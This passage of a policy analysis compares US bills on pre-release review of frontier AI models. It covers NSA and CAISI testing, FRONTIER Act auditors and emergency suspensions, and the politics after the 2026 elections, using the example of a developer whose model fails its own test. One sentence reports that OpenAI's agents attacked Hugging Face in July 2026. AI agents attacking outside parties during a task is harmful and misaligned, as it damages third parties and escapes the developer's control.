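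**The American AI Security Act.** The NSA would have until 1 July to finish its review, or until 31 July with the one extension that MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes. The company could not release the model on 21 June unless the NSA finished early. The company would generally have to adopt the NSA's recommendations before release, but if the NSA missed its deadline, it could release the model with its dangerous ability intact.

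The **Preserving American Dominance in AI Act** would require the company to run the government's own test and submit the results before release. If the company submitted them on 5 June and the Under Secretary accepted the notice that day, the review could last until 3 September. Officials who saw a bad result could instead finish in two weeks and forbid the release before 21 June. If they were slow, the company could arguably release on schedule, because the bill doesn't clearly require it to wait.

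None of these bills makes the company's own limit legally binding.

### The same case under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act makes the limit binding, at least on companies that have spent $1 billion or more on AI over the previous three years. The developer's revenue is high enough for the top tier, so its duties depend on its spending.

If the company had spent $12 billion, it would need a licensed auditor with continuing access to its records. If the auditor found the test result and decided on 5 June that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce by 8 June. The Secretary could give the company a week to fix the problem, then provisionally suspend the release on 15 June. That order could last until 30 July, and a final order could extend the suspension.

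If the company has spent only $4 billion, it would not need a licensed auditor. It would have a yearly compliance audit, but the next one might be months away. It would also not have to report the failed test as a critical safety incident, because the four kinds of incident in the House text all involve something worse, such as stolen model weights or a loss of control.

The company's report on the model, including its risk assessments, would be due only at release, so the Under Secretary might not learn of the danger until 21 June, when customers got access. That would be too late for an open-source release. Requiring developers to report, within 72 hours, any test result that crosses their own limits would close this gap with little extra burden.

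An employee might speak up sooner, but the FRONTIER Act doesn't protect employees from retaliation. Obernolte has a separate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, that would protect them. As of 16 June, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists selected bills, showed no action on that bill beyond its introduction.

Nobody at Commerce could formally declare that the company had broken its framework. An auditor could report a violation, but a court would have to rule on it. The US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive reports, could ask a court to make the company comply with its framework. If the framework forbids releasing a model above the limit, the order would block the release even without proof that a catastrophe was imminent.

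The company would have two good defences. It could argue that the federal government was using the lawsuit to get around the bill's emergency procedure, the only way federal officials may restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk. That argument would be weaker against a state, since the bill holds only federal officials to that procedure. The company could also raise the limit in its framework on 20 June, unless Commerce's minimum requirements prevented it.

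If the US Attorney General sued a company, no state could start a case over the same violation, and any state case already under way would pause. An administration friendly to the company could file a weak lawsuit and make the states wait for it to end.

Two bills outside the table differ on whether the government could hold up a release. Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make the company wait for a new department's decision, with no reported deadline. According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown only when a model causes certain catastrophic incidents, so it could not be used to block a release.

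### A standards body or a security agency

The main argument for leaving testing with a standards body is that companies already give CAISI access to their unreleased models. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that under H.R. 9363 CAISI could do "something similar to what they're really doing but maybe a little bit better", which seems about right.

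Voluntary testing works well when a company wants to find out what its model can do. The developer in the example already knows, and outside testing could only give it more trouble, so it has good reason not to volunteer.

CAISI's place in the Commerce Department is another concern, because the department's main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department, the State Department or the Pentagon. H.R. 9363 takes the smaller step of calling for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST for another Commerce office or become a separate agency within the department.

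Moving CAISI to another department would replace one conflict of interest with another, though, because every department has some other mission. The Energy Department wants AI companies' help with its research, the Pentagon wants to use their models, and the State Department has to consider relations with other countries. It would be better to keep the testers where companies trust them and let a different official act on what they find. H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act would together divide the work this way, provided Congress first settled the conflict between them over volunteered information.

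The case for a security agency rests largely on its staff's clearances, but that argument is stronger for some agencies than for others when the threat is biological. The NSA specializes in communications and computer networks, so it would have to borrow biologists. The Energy Department's laboratories already employ scientists who study biological threats.

Congress could divide the work among several agencies. The Great American AI Act draft would have had the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up a testbed programme together, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A similar arrangement could send biological tests to the Energy Department's laboratories and cyber tests to the NSA. One official would need to be in charge, because otherwise each agency might assume that another had found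 any problems.

The main drawback of using a security agency is secrecy. If the NSA approved the model in the example after asking for a better filter, outside researchers could not check whether the filter worked. Supporters can fairly reply that a secret test is better than no test. Congress could still require the agency to publish a short statement of each decision and send a full report to the congressional intelligence committees.

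### Private auditors or a new regulator

Private auditors are best placed to catch a company breaking its promises, because they could find out what its managers had seen and decided, while a government laboratory with a copy of the model might not be able to.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits, Saxena reports. Their support makes audits easier to write into law, though developers may like them partly because an auditor cannot stop a release.

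Auditors may not want to upset the companies that pay them. The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules partly address this. An auditor could lose its licence over an unsafe model unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which gives it a reason to record every serious weakness it finds.

That rule gives the auditor in the example a selfish reason to report the failed test, but it works only if somebody later discovers the problem. Most dangerous models probably won't cause a catastrophe in any given year, so an auditor's silence could go undetected for a long time. The Under Secretary would need to check some audits at random, which the bill allows but doesn't require.

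A new regulator could hire staff specifically to work on AI risk and concentrate on it without also having to promote the industry. Proposals range from an office, in the Romney bill, to a cabinet department, proposed by Sanders and Casar. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues, though that power wouldn't have to belong to a new agency.

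The best argument against a new regulator is that it would take too long to set up. It would have to find a director, write rules and compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. A developer could release several generations of models in the meantime.

Building the regulator around CAISI's existing staff would save time, but it might reduce the trust that CAISI relies on for access. Transformer doesn't expect CAISI to leave NIST soon. But Bullock thinks that Congress tends to act in short bursts after long quiet periods, and that a frightening event could set off the next burst. If he is right, Congress should expand CAISI's staff and computing power now, even if it can't yet agree on new legal powers. Giving powers to a working office would be much easier than creating one in the weeks after an accident.

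For the case above, the best arrangement would probably combine several of these bodies. An auditor could find the broken promise, a laboratory with cleared biologists could judge how serious the danger was, and an official could stop the release, subject to court review. The FRONTIER Act provides the auditor and the official but no government laboratory. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill has government testers but no auditor.

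### Which bills get committee votes

Three of the four bills to make the institute permanent cleared a committee. S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 did so in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans controlled the House. H.R. 9363 followed in June 2026, when Donald Trump was president and Republicans controlled both chambers. None of the five bills with compulsory powers appears to have had a committee vote.

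This pattern is real, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the bills had little time to get a vote. The Romney bill was introduced 15 days before the end of a Congress, and the American AI Security Act will have had less than eight weeks. The FRONTIER Act and Warner's bill date from the summer of an election year. Only Hawley and Blumenthal's bill had much time, and it went 14 months without a vote.

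Who chairs the committee also matters. Cantwell chaired the committee that approved her bill in 2024, and Joe Manchin chaired the one that approved his voluntary testing programme at the Energy Department. When Cantwell and Young reintroduced their bill in 2026, it went to a committee chaired by Ted Cruz, who had fought the earlier version. The committee appears not to have voted on it, although the bill was still entirely voluntary.

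The House sent the bills to committees with different responsibilities. The Science Committee oversees research agencies, so a bill about voluntary testing fits naturally within its work. The FRONTIER Act went first to the Energy and Commerce Committee, with the Science Committee taking the parts within its jurisdiction. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but even after a hearing the bill would have been a long way from a vote.

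Congress is sometimes willing to impose duties on technology companies. As of June 2026, Steptoe's tracker listed one enacted AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. Cruz sponsored the Senate version.

The victims of those images could describe what had happened to them, but a frontier model bill is much easier to postpone because it mostly addresses harm that hasn't happened yet. That began to change after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, Liccardo and 106 other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

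None of the three codification bills that cleared committee had received a floor vote by early December 2026.

### What expires on 3 January 2027

The three bills from 2024 have expired. The other six bills in the table will expire on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. The same deadline applies to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the AI Kill Switch Act, the ATOMIC Act and the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), a broader bill with a section on CAISI.

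H.R. 9363 will lose more progress than the other bills if it expires, because its 29–0 committee approval will expire too. AIP lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors, so the bill should be easy to reintroduce, but a new committee would have to approve it again. Proposals that nobody has introduced, such as Cantwell's framework and Anthropic's draft, have no expiry date.

### A Democratic Congress and Trump's veto

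In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of the 435 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56% of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

From January, Democrats will decide which bills get committee votes. This will be the first fair test of whether bills requiring review can clear a committee under a sympathetic chair, because the senators who wanted such a bill in 2024 did not introduce one until December.

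Passing a law will be much harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat's vote, an override would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

In *The Congress that could decide AI*, 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin thinks that an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but that a version with enough support to survive a veto might be too weak to be useful. He wants Congress to slow AI development, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

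Trump might not veto every bill. His administration has asked for a light national standard to replace state AI laws, so preempting those laws is the main thing Democrats could offer him in return for audits and an emergency power. The original FRONTIER Act was roughly that trade. Trahan's rewrite would let states keep stricter laws, which is better for the states but gives Trump less reason to sign.

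Democrats also disagree about what a law should do. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed an independent AI safety agency and a ban on superintelligence, according to Crowell & Moring. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill to prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. Representative-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, wants independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them. Wiener's plan could fit into the FRONTIER Act, but El-Sayed's and Khanna's would require a very different law.

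They may also argue over which committee should write it. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, and that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. A new bipartisan caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen House members but no power to approve bills.

Wiblin suggests looking for smaller measures with support in both parties, perhaps including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and kill switches. Some of these would help in the example. An engineer with legal protection might report the failed test before 21 June, but without an emergency power the government might still be unable to act on it.

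He also suggests putting money for the institute into a spending bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Transformer reports that a House rule limited the amount in H.R. 9363 to $20 million, a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. Democrats will control that committee from January and could raise the ceiling.

The Senate could also use its power to confirm senior officials. Under the Romney bill, senators could have questioned the nominee who would decide whether to block a model, and rejected anyone they thought would never do it. The FRONTIER Act gives them no vote on its Under Secretary, but they could still question a nominee for Secretary of Commerce, who would issue the emergency orders.

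Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature. As soon as a committee heard about the failed test, it could demand the results from the company, which CAISI could not do under any of the four codification bills. But the company's lawyers could easily spend 20 days negotiating what to hand over, and by then the model would be on sale.
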